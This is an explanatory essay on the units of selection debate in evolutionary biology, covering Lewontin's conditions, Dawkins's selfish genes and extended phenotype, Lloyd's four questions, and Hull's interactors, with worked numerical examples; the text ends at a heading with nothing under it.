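# The selfish gene and the units of selection debate

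## What a unit of selection is

The units of selection debate in biology and the philosophy of biology is about what natural selection acts on. Natural selection, which Charles Darwin set out in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), is the process by which inherited traits spread when they help their bearers survive and reproduce. Darwin mostly had individual organisms in mind. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the zoologist Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection is best understood as competition among genes, with organisms as the means by which genes pass from one generation to the next. Others have since made the case for organisms, groups of organisms, whole species and larger systems. Mayr (1997), in *The objects of selection*, reported that the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd had found nearly 200 books and papers on the question and regarded these as only a fraction of the total.

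### Lewontin's conditions

In a herd of deer that live among wolves, some deer run faster than others. The faster ones escape more often and so leave more fawns on average, and their fawns tend to be fast as well. After many generations, the average deer runs faster than its ancestors did.

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced explanations of this kind to three conditions, all of which the herd meets. He argued that a population evolves by natural selection if its members vary in form, physiology or behaviour, if the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and if parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations.

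The conditions require a correlation between parent and offspring, but it need not be genetic. A herd in which fast mothers taught their fawns to run would also satisfy them. The conditions do not require a struggle over scarce resources either. Two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds in a flask with more food than either can use are undergoing selection. The conditions can also apply to things other than organisms. If some herds grow and split while others dwindle, and daughter herds resemble the herds they came from, then herds meet the conditions just as deer do. Lewontin concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from the molecules that preceded life to ecosystems.

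Lewontin could cite experiments showing selection among molecules. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, and the faster copiers took over, although the tube contained no cells. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant only 2.0, although both doubled every minute without it. For most other levels the evidence in 1970 was much thinner, and Lewontin complained that biologists had a superabundance of theory about selection among populations, species and communities and almost no direct verification. The conditions show where selection could happen, but biologists still have to check whether it does.

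They do not quite guarantee change either. In 1985 Lewontin restated them, requiring only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait, and called them necessary and sufficient. Peter Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon. In a version with deer, two fast animals and two slow ones reproduce without mating. The fast pair leave three young between them and the slow pair leave one, but one of the fast pair's young is slow. The next generation again has two fast deer and two slow. The deer varied in speed, the fast ones reproduced more, and the young tended to resemble their parents, but the proportions did not change because imperfect inheritance cancelled the advantage of speed.

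### Genes and fitness in the herd

A gene is, roughly, a stretch of DNA that sits at a particular place on a chromosome and influences some trait. Deer carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, so they have two copies of most genes. The alternative versions of a gene that can occupy the same place are its alleles. Suppose a gene that affects the leg muscles has two alleles, F for faster running and S for slower. A deer's genotype is the combination of alleles it carries, which for this gene may be FF, FS or SS. Its phenotype is the resulting animal, including its muscles, speed and habits. Real running speed depends on many genes, as well as food and injury, so two deer with the same genotype need not run equally fast.

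Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, puts only one chromosome of each pair into each of them. A doe with the genotype FS therefore puts F into about half of her eggs and S into the other half. Before the paired chromosomes separate, they exchange matching segments. This exchange, called recombination, makes the chromosome in an egg a patchwork of the one the doe had from her mother and the one she had from her father. Her fawn gets half of her alleles, in a new arrangement, alongside half of its father's, so she passes on alleles but not her whole genotype. In *Units and Levels of Selection*, a chapter for a Cambridge companion to the philosophy of biology, Lloyd writes that a main support of the case for the gene is that meiosis and recombination destroy every genotype after a single generation in sexual species.

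Fitness is the expected number of offspring. A doe with an even chance of leaving no fawns and an even chance of leaving ten has a fitness of five, though she will never leave exactly five. The word "expected" is there to exclude luck. If lightning kills the fastest deer in the herd before it breeds, most biologists would not say that selection acted against speed. Some writers prefer to count only the offspring that an animal actually has, and Godfrey-Smith thinks they can do so without giving up anything essential in the theory. The term can also apply to things other than animals. An allele's fitness is its expected number of copies, and a herd's might be its expected number of daughter herds.

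With fitnesses in hand one can calculate how quickly a type spreads. In the simplest model animals reproduce without mating and copy themselves exactly. If a fraction p of the herd is fast, and fast and slow deer leave on average W_F and W_S offspring, then the fraction in the next generation is

p′ = pW_F / (pW_F + (1 − p)W_S).

If one deer in ten is fast, and fast deer leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 that slow deer leave, the fast share rises from 10 per cent to about 10.9 per cent in one generation. Nobody watching the herd would notice that change, but the share reaches roughly half after 23 generations. Real deer do not reproduce like this, but the arithmetic explains why biologists take small advantages seriously.

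### Lloyd's four questions

When Dawkins wrote *The Selfish Gene*, many biologists explained traits by their usefulness to the group or the species, an approach that Vero Wynne-Edwards had defended in a book. Dawkins opened by attacking this approach. In a passage that ProSocial World's *Why is everyone still so muddled about selfish genes* reprints, he criticized Konrad Lorenz, Robert Ardrey and Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt for assuming in their popular books that what counts in evolution is the good of the species "rather than the good of the individual (or the gene)".

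A deer and an allele have different roles in selection, so they are not rival candidates for the unit of selection in the way that a deer and a herd might be. Dawkins later distinguished the things that get copied from the "vehicles" that carry them, and the philosopher David Hull recast the vehicle's role under the name "interactor". Lloyd thought that two roles were still too few. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005, revised 2024), she argues that people who ask for "the" unit of selection may be asking any of four questions, or several at once.

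One question about units of selection is what counts as the replicator, the thing whose structure passes directly into its copies. In a deer herd, an allele F is a replicator, but a doe is not, because her fawn is not a copy of her. A replicator can also be longer than a single gene. Recombination seldom separates genes that lie close together, so F and a near neighbour may travel as a block for many generations, and the block then behaves as a replicator. For this reason, Lewontin at one point wanted geneticists to track whole genomes. Dawkins wrote that if the blocks are large, the effective replicator is a large piece of DNA, and his argument would still apply to it. The philosopher James Griesemer objects to the notion of copying and prefers to speak of "reproducers", which pass on material, genetic and otherwise, from which offspring develop. A doe does qualify as a reproducer.

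Lloyd also asks what the interactor is, meaning the entity that interacts with its environment as a whole in a way that makes copying unequal. The natural answer here is the deer, because wolves chase individual animals and allele F gains or loses copies depending on whether they escape. But the herd could be an interactor too. If herds with many watchful members lose fewer animals, a deer's prospects depend partly on which herd it belongs to. Biologists test for such effects with a form of regression that estimates how much a group trait adds to an individual's success after allowing for the individual's own traits. This test can identify interactors at several levels at once.

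A unit of selection can also be the owner of an adaptation, which Lloyd calls the "manifestor". This is the entity whose design has improved. A deer's long legs and large heart work together to make it run, so the deer owns the adaptation. A herd that moves quickly because each of its members does has no adaptation of its own. It would need a trait that made sense only as a feature of the group, perhaps an arrangement of sentries.

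The last of the four questions is what the beneficiary is, meaning the thing that lasts and multiplies in the long run because of selection. Every deer now alive will soon die, and recombination will break up its genotype, but F may by then exist in more copies than ever. For Dawkins this is the central fact about evolution. One could also name the species or the lineage as the long-run beneficiary, but Lloyd says she has not found anyone who does. She also points out, correcting Dawkins, that no particular molecule survives either, only copies of it, so the gene that benefits must be something like a piece of information.

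Dawkins does not answer these questions separately. On Lloyd's reading, he infers what owns an adaptation from what benefits from it. Only replicators last long enough to benefit from an adaptation over the course of selection, so adaptations belong to replicators, and the deer's legs are ultimately tools of F. Someone who thinks the legs belong to the deer can agree with him about which things get copied, which things the wolves catch and which things last, and disagree only about whether lasting longest makes something the owner.

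In the herd, the interactor and the owner of the adaptation are the same animal, so the two questions are easy to confuse. The difference is easier to see in honeybees, where using the barbed sting kills the worker but protects the colony. Suárez and Lloyd's *Units of Selection* therefore assigns the adaptation to the colony, even though the sting is part of a single bee's body.

### Two senses of "adaptation"

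Biologists use "adaptation" in two ways, which complicates the question about ownership. Some apply it to any trait that has spread through selection. Others reserve it for traits that selection has built up over time, and that work well and go beyond anything in the original population. Lloyd calls the first the selection-product sense and the second the engineering sense.

Her example of an adaptation in only the first sense is the dark colour of the peppered moth. When industrial pollution changed the moths' surroundings, the dark ones did better and their share of the population rose. Dark moths had existed before the pollution and were built no differently, so selection changed only how common they were. The beaks of Darwin's finches are adaptations in both senses, because selection worked over a long period on a changing stock of variation and produced shapes, suited to particular seeds,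 that no bird in the ancestral population had.

The same goes for the deer. If a tenth of the herd could always run at 60 kilometres an hour and now all of them can, selection has made an old trait common. But if the typical deer now runs at 80, on longer legs than any of its ancestors had, selection has helped to build a new trait.

Godfrey-Smith thinks selection can help build traits. The botanist Hugo de Vries thought it built nothing, and called natural selection "only a sieve", which discards variants that mutation has already supplied. But the finches suggest that selection also affects which variants arise later. Once it has made a slightly deeper beak common, there are many more birds in which a further mutation can deepen it again.

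A trait can be an adaptation in one sense but not the other. The biologist George Williams, whose *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) prepared the ground for Dawkins, discussed experiments in which C. H. Waddington bred fruit flies for a deformity of the thorax until it appeared reliably. The deformity was a product of artificial selection, and so an adaptation in the weaker sense. Williams did not call it an adaptation, because a fly with disrupted development is not better designed for anything. The difference matters most when the candidate is a group. Evidence that selection has acted on herds shows that the herd is an interactor, and perhaps that it has adaptations in the weaker sense, but not that it has any design. Lloyd holds that the most common error readers make in interpreting research on interactors is to take evidence of an interactor as proof of design.

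### Lloyd as a party to the dispute

Lloyd's scheme is the standard guide to these arguments, but she also takes sides in them. In her chapter, she calls Dawkins "the primary source of several of the confusions" that she sets out to clear up. In her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she defends selection among groups as a powerful and well-tested process, and attributes much of the resistance to it to ignorance of the experiments. Some of the people she criticises have still found the scheme useful. John Maynard Smith, a leading sceptic about group selection, wrote in 2001 that she was right that much of the confusion arose because different authors used the same terms with different meanings. He feared that the confusion would not end easily.

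Other philosophers reject this diagnosis. Godfrey-Smith has written that questions about the unit of selection "are not ambiguous". In his view, the units at any level are the members of a population that varies, reproduces and inherits. Suárez and Lloyd wrote their book largely as a reply to this view. They list three roles where Lloyd had listed four, because they no longer count the beneficiary separately. The number of roles is therefore less settled than the encyclopedia entry might suggest.

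In *Review of Javier Suárez and Elisabeth A. Lloyd, Units of Selection*, the philosopher Sandy Boucher objects that one can accept every distinction between the roles and still hold that only one of them makes something a unit of selection. Stephen Jay Gould applied the term only to interactors, and Dawkins at one time applied it only to replicators. Boucher also doubts that the owners of adaptations are a separate kind of unit, since they are just interactors that have evolved a certain sort of trait. In the same way, dogs and mammals are "not really 'two types of animals'".

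This objection seems right, but it only counts against using the term "unit of selection" for four different things, and the four questions remain. "The gene is the unit of selection" may mean that alleles are the things selection leaves more or fewer copies of, which hardly anyone would deny in the case of the deer. It may also mean that the deer's legs exist to benefit the alleles, which many biologists who accept the first claim deny.

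## Why Williams and Dawkins chose the gene

Williams and Dawkins reached the gene by elimination. They looked for something that lasts long enough for selection to improve it bit by bit, and they concluded that organisms do not last long enough and that short pieces of DNA do. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Selection produces complicated adaptations by adding up small changes over many generations.
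2. Changes can add up only in something that lasts through those generations, either as a single object or as a line of accurate copies.
3. Phenotypes do not last, because every organism dies.
4. Genotypes do not last in sexual species, because recombination breaks them up in every generation.
5. Short stretches of DNA do last, as copies.
6. So selection adds up changes in short stretches of DNA.

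Dawkins's further claim, that adaptations exist for the good of genes, also needs the premise that adaptations are for the good of whatever lasts.

Williams used Socrates to illustrate how phenotypes and genotypes are lost, in a passage that the blog post *GC Williams and Socrates* (2013) reprints. Socrates was the product of his parents' genes, his experiences and the food he ate. He may have left many children, but the hemlock destroyed his phenotype, and something else would soon have done so if the hemlock had not. However selection acted on Greek phenotypes, it could not have had a cumulative effect by itself. His genes may still be with us, but his genotype is gone, because "meiosis and recombination destroy genotypes as surely as death".

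A commenter on the post noted that "genotype", as Williams uses it, hardly refers to a type. Williams means a person's whole genome, and two people picked at random differ at about three million places in their DNA, so almost nobody shares a genotype with anyone else. Biologists usually use the word for only the part of the genotype that interests them. In that sense, the genotype FF appears in every generation of the deer herd, but so do fast deer. Williams therefore needs more than recurrence to distinguish the allele F from a pair of fast legs.

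Genes differ from body parts in being copied. A fawn's F gene came from its mother's, and if a mutation altered the one in her egg, the fawn has the altered version. But if a wolf maims the mother's leg, her later fawns still grow four sound legs. Godfrey-Smith (2000) builds this difference into a definition in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, where one thing is a replicate of another if the two are similar and the earlier one helped produce the later one in a way that explains the similarity. Genes meet this definition, but thumbs do not, even though they recur just as reliably.

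### How long a stretch of DNA lasts

Williams set a criterion for how permanent hereditary information must be to count as a gene. In evolutionary theory, he defined a gene as any hereditary information whose selection bias is several or many times its rate of endogenous change. Selection bias is the rate at which selection makes the information more or less common than its alternatives. Endogenous change is change from within, chiefly through mutation and recombination. An allele with a 1 per cent advantage that mutates once in a million copyings easily meets the criterion, since its advantage is 10,000 times its mutation rate. The whole genotype of a deer does not meet it, because the genotype breaks up every time the deer breeds, and no realistic advantage is several times that rate of change.

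Longer stretches of DNA tend to be broken sooner by recombination. If a stretch has probability r of breaking in each generation, the chance that it is still whole after n generations is (1 − r)ⁿ, and it lasts 1/r generations on average. With a 0.01 chance of breaking, a stretch lasts 100 generations on average, and about half of such stretches have broken after 69. If breaks occur at a rate of one per hundred million bases (the chemical letters of DNA) per generation, roughly the human rate, a stretch of 1,000 bases has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking in each generation and lasts about 100,000 generations on average. A stretch of a million bases lasts about 100. A chromosome of a hundred million bases has an average of one break per generation, so it seldom stays whole for more than a few generations.

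These figures leave out mutation, which shortens the lifetimes. They also count every exchange as a break, although an exchange between two identical stretches changes nothing. With either correction, lifetimes would still fall as stretches get longer, and there would be no length at which DNA stops being a gene.

Dawkins accepted this. When a critic asked how anyone could tell a single gene from a row of closely linked ones, Dawkins replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) that "gene" is an "asymptotic" concept, a matter of degree. He would treat the row as a single gene if it were much less likely to split than to be eliminated by selection.

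This means that stronger selection allows longer genes. A million-base stretch, with its 1 per cent chance of breaking, may count as one gene if it confers an advantage of 10 per cent, but not if the advantage is only 0.1 per cent. A 1,000-base stretch would easily count even with the smaller advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) reports the opposite, that greater selection pressure makes for smaller genes, which seems inconsistent with Dawkins's own test.

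Molecular biologists need other units. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer proposed replacing "the gene" with separate terms for the smallest unit that can mutate, the smallest that can recombine, and, roughly, the unit that specifies a protein. Dawkins suggested "optimon" for the unit that adaptations exist to benefit. He accepted that its boundaries were blurred, and pointed out that the boundaries of individual organisms can be blurred too, as in plants that spread by sending out shoots.

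If a gene is defined as whatever lasts long enough for selection to act on it, then "selection acts on genes" is partly true by definition. The claim has empirical content because recombination makes the lasting pieces short. Dawkins accepted that with sex but no exchange of segments, whole chromosomes would be replicators and adaptations would be for the good of the chromosome. In a species without sex, the entire genome would be one replicator, and R. A. Fisher had already treated it as a single gene in 1930. The argument therefore singles out short stretches of DNA only in species that mix their genes, and meiosis did not exist for at least half the history of life.

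Williams's criterion is also harder to apply than it looks. In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, Frank (2011) turned it into a ratio of the change that selection causes to the change that imperfect transmission causes. Take a harmful allele at frequency q that lowers fitness by s and arises by mutation at a rate μ. In the simplest model, selection removes it at the rate sq(1 − q) and mutation adds it at the rate μ(1 − q), so the ratio is

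sq/μ.

If s is 0.1 and μ is one in a million, selection is 50,000 times as strong as mutation when half the population carries the allele. As selection makes the allele rarer, the ratio falls, and the two forces balance when one individual in 100,000 carries it. Below that frequency, mutation is stronger. Whether an allele meets the criterion therefore depends on how common it is. Frank rejects the looser claim that information accumulates if selection is stronger under at least some conditions, calling it a weak statement that turns Williams's clarity into a muddle. He prefers to work out the ratio separately for each problem, for groups as well as alleles. The criterion is not specific to DNA, and a group could meet it if groups changed slowly enough from within.

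### Rowing crews

Dawkins used an analogy with the Oxford and Cambridge boat race to explain how wolves catching whole deer could favour one allele over another. No oarsman can win on his own. A coach has several candidates for each seat, and to find the best crew he makes up crews at random, races them, shuffles the men and races them again. A strong oarsman will lose some races because of weak companions, but over many races he will win more often than his rivals for the same seat. The oarsmen are genes, the boat is a body, and the rivals for a seat are the alleles that could occupy one place on a chromosome.

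The coach can judge individual oarsmen only because he keeps shuffling them between boats. If the crews stayed together, he could find the fastest crew, but a poor oarsman in a good boat would keep his seat. Recombination similarly breaks up genotypes, which lets selection distinguish between their parts.

The study guide Bibliomania's *The Selfish Gene* notes that, in Dawkins's rowing analogy, a good oarsman must also suit the rest of the crew. For Dawkins, an allele's only real rivals are the alternative alleles at the same place on the chromosome. The other genes in the body are part of its surroundings, like food, temperature and predators. An allele that does well alongside some genes and badly alongside others spreads if it does better than its rivals on average. Dawkins can therefore hold that genes both cooperate in building a body and compete.

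### Kinds of replicator

Dawkins came to prefer "replicator" to "gene", partly to avoid arguments about what a gene is and partly to cover things that are not made of DNA. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), he defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". This includes a page that someone photocopies, so he needed a way to distinguish the replicators that matter in evolution.

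Three properties make a replicator successful: longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. Dawkins used "longevity" mainly to mean how long the pattern lasts in the form of copies. Fecundity is the rate at which copies appear, and it determined which RNA came to predominate in Spiegelman's test tube. Copying fidelity matters more the longer selection has to work. If each copying has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of a line of 1,000 copies without any error is about 1 in 23,000. If the chance of error is 1 in 100,000, it is 99 per cent. Cells have evolved machinery that finds and repairs errors in DNA.

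Dawkins also distinguished active replicators from passive ones. An active replicator affects its own chances of being copied, as F does through the deer's legs, while a passive one does not. He separately distinguished germ-line replicators, whose copies could continue without limit, from dead-end replicators, whose copies cannot. The F in a doe's egg is a germ-line replicator. Her skin cells also copy F many times, but all those copies die with her, so the F in her skin is a dead-end replicator. Dawkins thought adaptations benefit replicators that are both active and germ-line.

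The immune system shows why the two distinctions are worth keeping apart. Some white blood cells that recognise invaders mutate their recognition genes at a very high rate. Cells that happen to fit an invader multiply, and their descendants fit it more and more tightly. This is selection, and it produces cumulative improvement within weeks, but the improved genes are in body cells and disappear when the animal dies. The inherited genes that make this process possible are active germ-line replicators.

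Dawkins said that when a stick insect reproduces without sex, only its genome is a replicator, not the insect itself, even though recombination does not break up its genotype and its daughters closely resemble it. His reason was that the insect does not pass on changes in its structure. If it loses a leg, its daughters still have six, whereas a change in the genome of its egg appears in the daughter and in her descendants.

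Hull disagreed and counted whole asexual organisms as replicators. Godfrey-Smith sides with Hull, arguing that the mother is responsible for her daughters' overall similarity to her. He adds that anything can be a replicator with respect to some changes and not others, which seems the best way to treat the insect. It is not a replicator with respect to lost legs, but it may be one with respect to inherited differences, although Dawkins could still say that the genome is responsible for passing those on. The rule that only changes in DNA sequence are inherited also has exceptions, because some organisms pass on changes in the chemical marking of their DNA that leave the sequence unchanged.

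Dawkins's best-known replicator outside biology is the meme, a unit of culture that spreads by imitation. He coined the word in *The Selfish Gene* to sound like "gene", and gave tunes, catchphrases and fashions as examples. He admitted that his argument was weak on copying fidelity, and he could find nothing in culture that corresponded to alleles or chromosomes. Godfrey-Smith accepts that some cultural replicators exist but suspects they are rare or unimportant. People usually pick up a custom or an opinion from many sources and adjust it to their own preferences, so there is no line of copies to trace. By 2022, when the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy revised its entry, researchers had largely abandoned memes, though some of the ideas survived in theories of how genes and culture evolve together.

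### Midgley and the word "selfish"

The philosopher Mary Midgley attacked *The Selfish Gene* in a 1979 article, "Gene-juggling". She wrote, in a line Dawkins quoted in his reply, that "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". She took his central point to be that human emotions are wholly self-interested, and thought he had defended it by speculating about the emotions of genes.

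Dawkins replied that he had defined "selfish" in terms of behaviour, not motives. An entity is altruistic if it behaves in a way that increases another's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfish if it does the opposite. An oak that grew fewer leaves than would be best for it, and so shaded nearby saplings less, would count as altruistic. He noted that philosophers do not object when physicists attribute "charm" to particles.

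Dawkins thought that selfish genes could produce unselfish animals. Selection among genes explains why mothers make sacrifices, for example, because young whose mothers care for them are more likely to survive and pass on the genes that led to that care.

Midgley also objected to Dawkins's genetics. She argued that selection could work by competition between genes only if behaviour divided into separate units, each governed by a single gene. Dawkins answered that a "gene for" a trait is only a gene that makes a difference to it, compared with an alternative at the same place and in a normal environment. If one allele caused a brain lesion that prevented people from learning to read, the usual allele would by this convention be a gene for reading, although reading depends on a vast number of genes and on schooling. He compared DNA to a cake recipe, in which changing one word can change the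 whole cake even though no crumb corresponds to a particular word.

Dawkins has the better arguments in these exchanges, but Midgley's complaint about his language has more merit than he allowed. Under his definition, every allele that selection favours is selfish, including those behind maternal care, because it raises its own chances of survival at the expense of its rivals. "Selfish" therefore adds nothing to "successful". Dawkins also insisted that, given biologists' definitions, we are literally robot vehicles "blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes". Although he had defined "selfish" in terms of behaviour, "programmed" suggests a programmer. Godfrey-Smith thinks such hints of agency explain why many readers have found a moral and political message in Dawkins's biology.

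Dawkins later had some doubts about the word "selfish". According to the LitCharts study guide to *The Selfish Gene*, he suggested in an epilogue for the book's fortieth anniversary that "immortal" might have been a better choice. It would have directed readers to the argument from permanence.

### Selection without replicators

The premise most open to attack is that changes can add up only in something that lasts. Godfrey-Smith denies it because Lewontin's conditions don't require any individual to be a copy of another. Parents and offspring need only be more alike than random pairs from the population. Godfrey-Smith concludes that replicators are not strictly necessary for evolution by natural selection.

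The encyclopedia entry illustrates this with numbers. Two asexual creatures have sizes 0.75 and 1. The smaller leaves three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95, and the larger leaves four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. Five of the seven offspring differ in size from their parent. The two families average 0.85 and 0.9, so a difference of 0.25 between the parents becomes a difference of only 0.05 between their families. Heritability, the slope that relates the size of offspring to the size of their parents, is therefore

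0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

The parents' average size was 0.875 and the offspring's was about 0.879. If both parents had left the same number of young, with the same family averages, the offspring would have averaged 0.875 again, so the increase is entirely due to selection.

Higher heritability does not require better copies either. In a second version, the smaller creature's young measure 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the larger one's measure 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.25. Each family's average now equals the parent's size, so heritability is 1, although only one of the seven offspring matches its parent. The population average rises to about 0.893. If selection and this resemblance continue, the average can keep rising, so change can accumulate in the population without anything in it having to last.

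A defender of replicators can reply that offspring which differ from their parents have in effect mutated. On this view, the examples mix selection with mutation, and looking only at replicators shows what selection would do on its own. The entry treats this reply with some sympathy and suggests that the two approaches are compatible, but it concedes that populations can evolve by natural selection without accurate copying. Whether something counts as an accurate copy also depends on how closely one looks, since no parent and offspring are identical in every detail.

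Godfrey-Smith asks what heredity might look like if no particular structure lasted even through a single life. A creature might receive DNA from its parents, use it to make proteins and then break the DNA down. At the end of its life, it would make new DNA from the proteins. A mutation in either material would pass to its offspring. One could still say that a replicator alternates between DNA and protein. But if the information passed through more materials, with more causes affecting it at each stage, there would eventually be no identifiable line of copies, even though offspring still resembled their parents. No known organism treats its genes like this, but the songs that young birds learn from adults go through a similar process, from sound to structures in the brain and back to sound.

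Godfrey-Smith also narrows what replicators explain. He accepts Lewontin's complaint that genes do not replicate themselves, because proteins make the copies. He compares a gene to a page on a photocopier, which does not do the copying but accounts for what appears on the copy. Genes in this role explain why offspring inherit their parents' differences, but explaining how an egg becomes a deer takes the whole life cycle.

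Griesemer wants to replace the replicator with the reproducer, which must pass material parts of itself to its offspring, as a doe does through her eggs. Godfrey-Smith objects that retroviruses evolve by natural selection without doing this. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA. The infected cell acquires a DNA version and uses it to make new RNA and a new coat, so no part of the parent virus need be present in its descendants. Griesemer has answered that this objection overstates the importance of material overlap, and that he is mainly concerned with parents causing their offspring. His answer meets the objection, but it brings his notion closer to the copying he wanted to replace.

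If selection can occur without replicators, it may have produced them. In Pierrick Bourrat's models, populations that begin with no heritability tend to evolve towards replication once small random mutations can make inheritance more or less faithful. This would help to explain why nearly all inheritance now depends on accurate copying, and it makes the gene's importance a fact about life on Earth rather than a requirement of selection. Godfrey-Smith accepts that importance, citing John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's argument that perhaps only the copying of DNA and RNA, among chemical systems, can reliably pass on an unlimited range of variations.

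Dawkins has not changed his mind about the main point. In *Foxes In The Snow*, his foreword to a 2018 edition of Williams's book (republished online by the Poetry Of Reality Team, 2025), he calls the reasoning of the Socrates passage "clear and irrefutable". That is fair to what Williams wrote about Socrates, whose genotype died with him but whose genes may have survived. But the average Greek could have become wiser over the centuries through nothing more than children tending to take after their parents.

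## Bodies as vehicles, and gene effects outside the body

In his 1977 essay "Caring Groups and Selfish Genes", Stephen Jay Gould objected to Dawkins that selection cannot "see" genes. A wolf or a hard winter kills or spares the whole animal, and every allele inside shares its fate. Ernst Mayr had argued along similar lines two years earlier. In a passage that Idiomdrottning's *Unit of Selection* reprints, Gould wrote that genes supply variation, organisms are the units of selection, and evolutionary change happens in groups of interacting organisms.

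The objection also concerns how bodies develop. As Godfrey-Smith reconstructs it, selection could act on single genes only if each gene contributed a separate part of the organism, and genes do not build bodies that way. Allele F, for example, does not produce a separate piece of leg that predation by wolves could act on alone.

Selection can favour an allele without acting on it directly. Suppose that a herd of 100 deer goes into the winter with 25 FF, 50 FS and 25 SS animals, and that 80 per cent of the FF deer survive, 70 per cent of the FS and 60 per cent of the SS. In spring there are 20 FF deer, 35 FS and 15 SS. The herd began with 100 copies of each allele and now has 75 copies of F and 65 of S, so F's share has risen from 50 per cent to about 54. Wolves prey on whole deer, and no part of a deer is produced by F alone, but a copy of F still had a better chance than a copy of S of lasting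 until spring.

Dawkins agreed that the wolves act on whole deer. He called the deer a vehicle and replied that the survival of replicators and the selection of vehicles are two aspects of one process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, on his view, vehicles are the proximate targets of selection.

The distinction between replicators and vehicles answers the objection that genes are invisible to selection, and it gives organisms the role that Gould wanted for them. But it does not treat the two as equals. In *Replicators and Vehicles*, Dawkins wrote that all adaptations are for the preservation of DNA, while DNA "is not 'for' anything". Counting alleles also does not show that they cause evolutionary change rather than record it. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, held that interactors, not replicators, are the causal unit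 of selection.

### Why Hull replaced "vehicle" with "interactor"

Hull thought the two sides were stressing different parts of the same process. In 1980, he pointed out that Dawkins gave replicators two roles, producing copies of themselves and influencing whether they and their copies survived. Hull kept "replicator" for whatever plays the first role and introduced "interactor" for whatever plays the second. On his account, selection is the process in which some interactors multiply and others die out, making the replicators that produced them more or less common.

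Hull's concept of an interactor differs from Dawkins's concept of a vehicle. Dawkins defined a vehicle as a fairly discrete entity that houses replicators and that one can regard as "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators that ride inside it". Hull defined an interactor without referring to passengers or a program, and he left open what the interaction is ultimately for.

An interactor need not contain anything, so an allele or a chromosome can be one. The same entity can also be both a replicator and an interactor, as Hull thought asexual organisms were. He was even willing to count sexual organisms as replicators if their species had little genetic variability, since their offspring would then closely resemble them. He warned that familiar examples with sexual animals are a poor guide to much of the living world, where asexual and mixed reproduction are common.

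Mayr objected to Hull's term "interactor", arguing that selection is mostly a process of elimination and that interaction is not conspicuous in it. He also thought it misleading to call the individuals left after the elimination the "targets" of selection, and he proposed "selecton" for the individual or social group that selection favours. In an earlier version of her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Lloyd found it hard to see why anyone would make the first objection, given how Hull had defined "interactor".

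She seems right. A deer that starves because it cannot dig through snow is interacting with its environment, even though nothing picks it out. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson raised the more serious difficulty that Hull's definition gives little help when several things are candidates for the role, as when an animal builds its own armour.

### From a caddis case to a cuckoo's host

The larvae of many caddis flies live in streams, in cases they make by fastening sand, stones or bits of plant together with silk. A fish that attacks a larva encounters its case as well. In *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins argued that the distinction biologists normally draw between the larva's phenotype and the case it makes is arbitrary.

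His argument starts from the fact that a typical gene directly specifies only a protein, and its other effects follow from what that protein does. F lengthens a deer's stride through a long series of events in growing muscle and bone. In the same way, an allele might alter a caddis larva's nerves, changing which stones it picks up and therefore the colour of its case. If the case then matched the stream bed and fish overlooked it, selection would favour the allele just as it would favour one for well-camouflaged skin, although the series of causes is one step longer for the case.

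Dawkins reasoned that if the larva's case is an adaptation, selection must have improved it, and selection could have done so only if larvae had once differed genetically in the cases they built. He did not need to find a gene for stone colour to make this argument. The inference is sound for anyone who accepts that the case is an adaptation, but it does not show which genes were involved or how much they mattered.

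A beaver's dam creates a lake, which lets beavers reach trees by water instead of crossing land where predators can catch them. An allele that changes how beavers build may therefore have an effect as wide as the lake. Several beavers may work on one dam, so the genes that shape it can be in several bodies. Dawkins did not see this as a problem, since many genes also contribute to a single leg.

The same reasoning applies to living things, which have genes of their own, unlike stones and branches. Hairworms grow inside crickets and have to reach water to complete their life cycle, and infected crickets jump into it. If some worm alleles make the jump more likely than others do, it is part of the worm's phenotype even though the cricket performs it. The two animals need not be in contact. A reed warbler feeds a young cuckoo in response to its begging, and Dawkins would count the warbler's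 behaviour among the effects of the cuckoo's genes.

Dawkins summed this up in his "central theorem of the extended phenotype", which holds that an animal's behaviour tends to maximise the survival of the genes for that behaviour, whether or not those genes are in the animal performing it. This is only a tendency because selection also acts on the host. A cricket's genes do better if it stays on dry land, so selection will favour any that help it resist a parasite that drives it into water.

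### The test for an extended phenotype

Almost everything an organism does changes its surroundings, so Dawkins limited which effects count as part of a gene's extended phenotype. An effect counts only if it varies with which allele of the gene is present, and if that variation changes how well the alleles survive.

People often ask Dawkins whether a building is part of its architect's extended phenotype. He says no, because the building's design doesn't make the architect's particular alleles more or less likely to spread. A deer's hoof prints probably aren't part of its extended phenotype either. Alleles that change the hoof change the print, but the print normally has no effect on the deer. If wolves began to hunt by following prints, alleles for shallow prints would gain an advantage, and the prints would then be part of the deer's extended phenotype.

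The second condition also separates Dawkins's idea from niche construction. Niche construction covers any change to the surroundings that alters later selection and, as Wells notes in *The extended phenotype(s)*, treats an animal's artefacts as part of its environment.

### Viruses and climbing caterpillars

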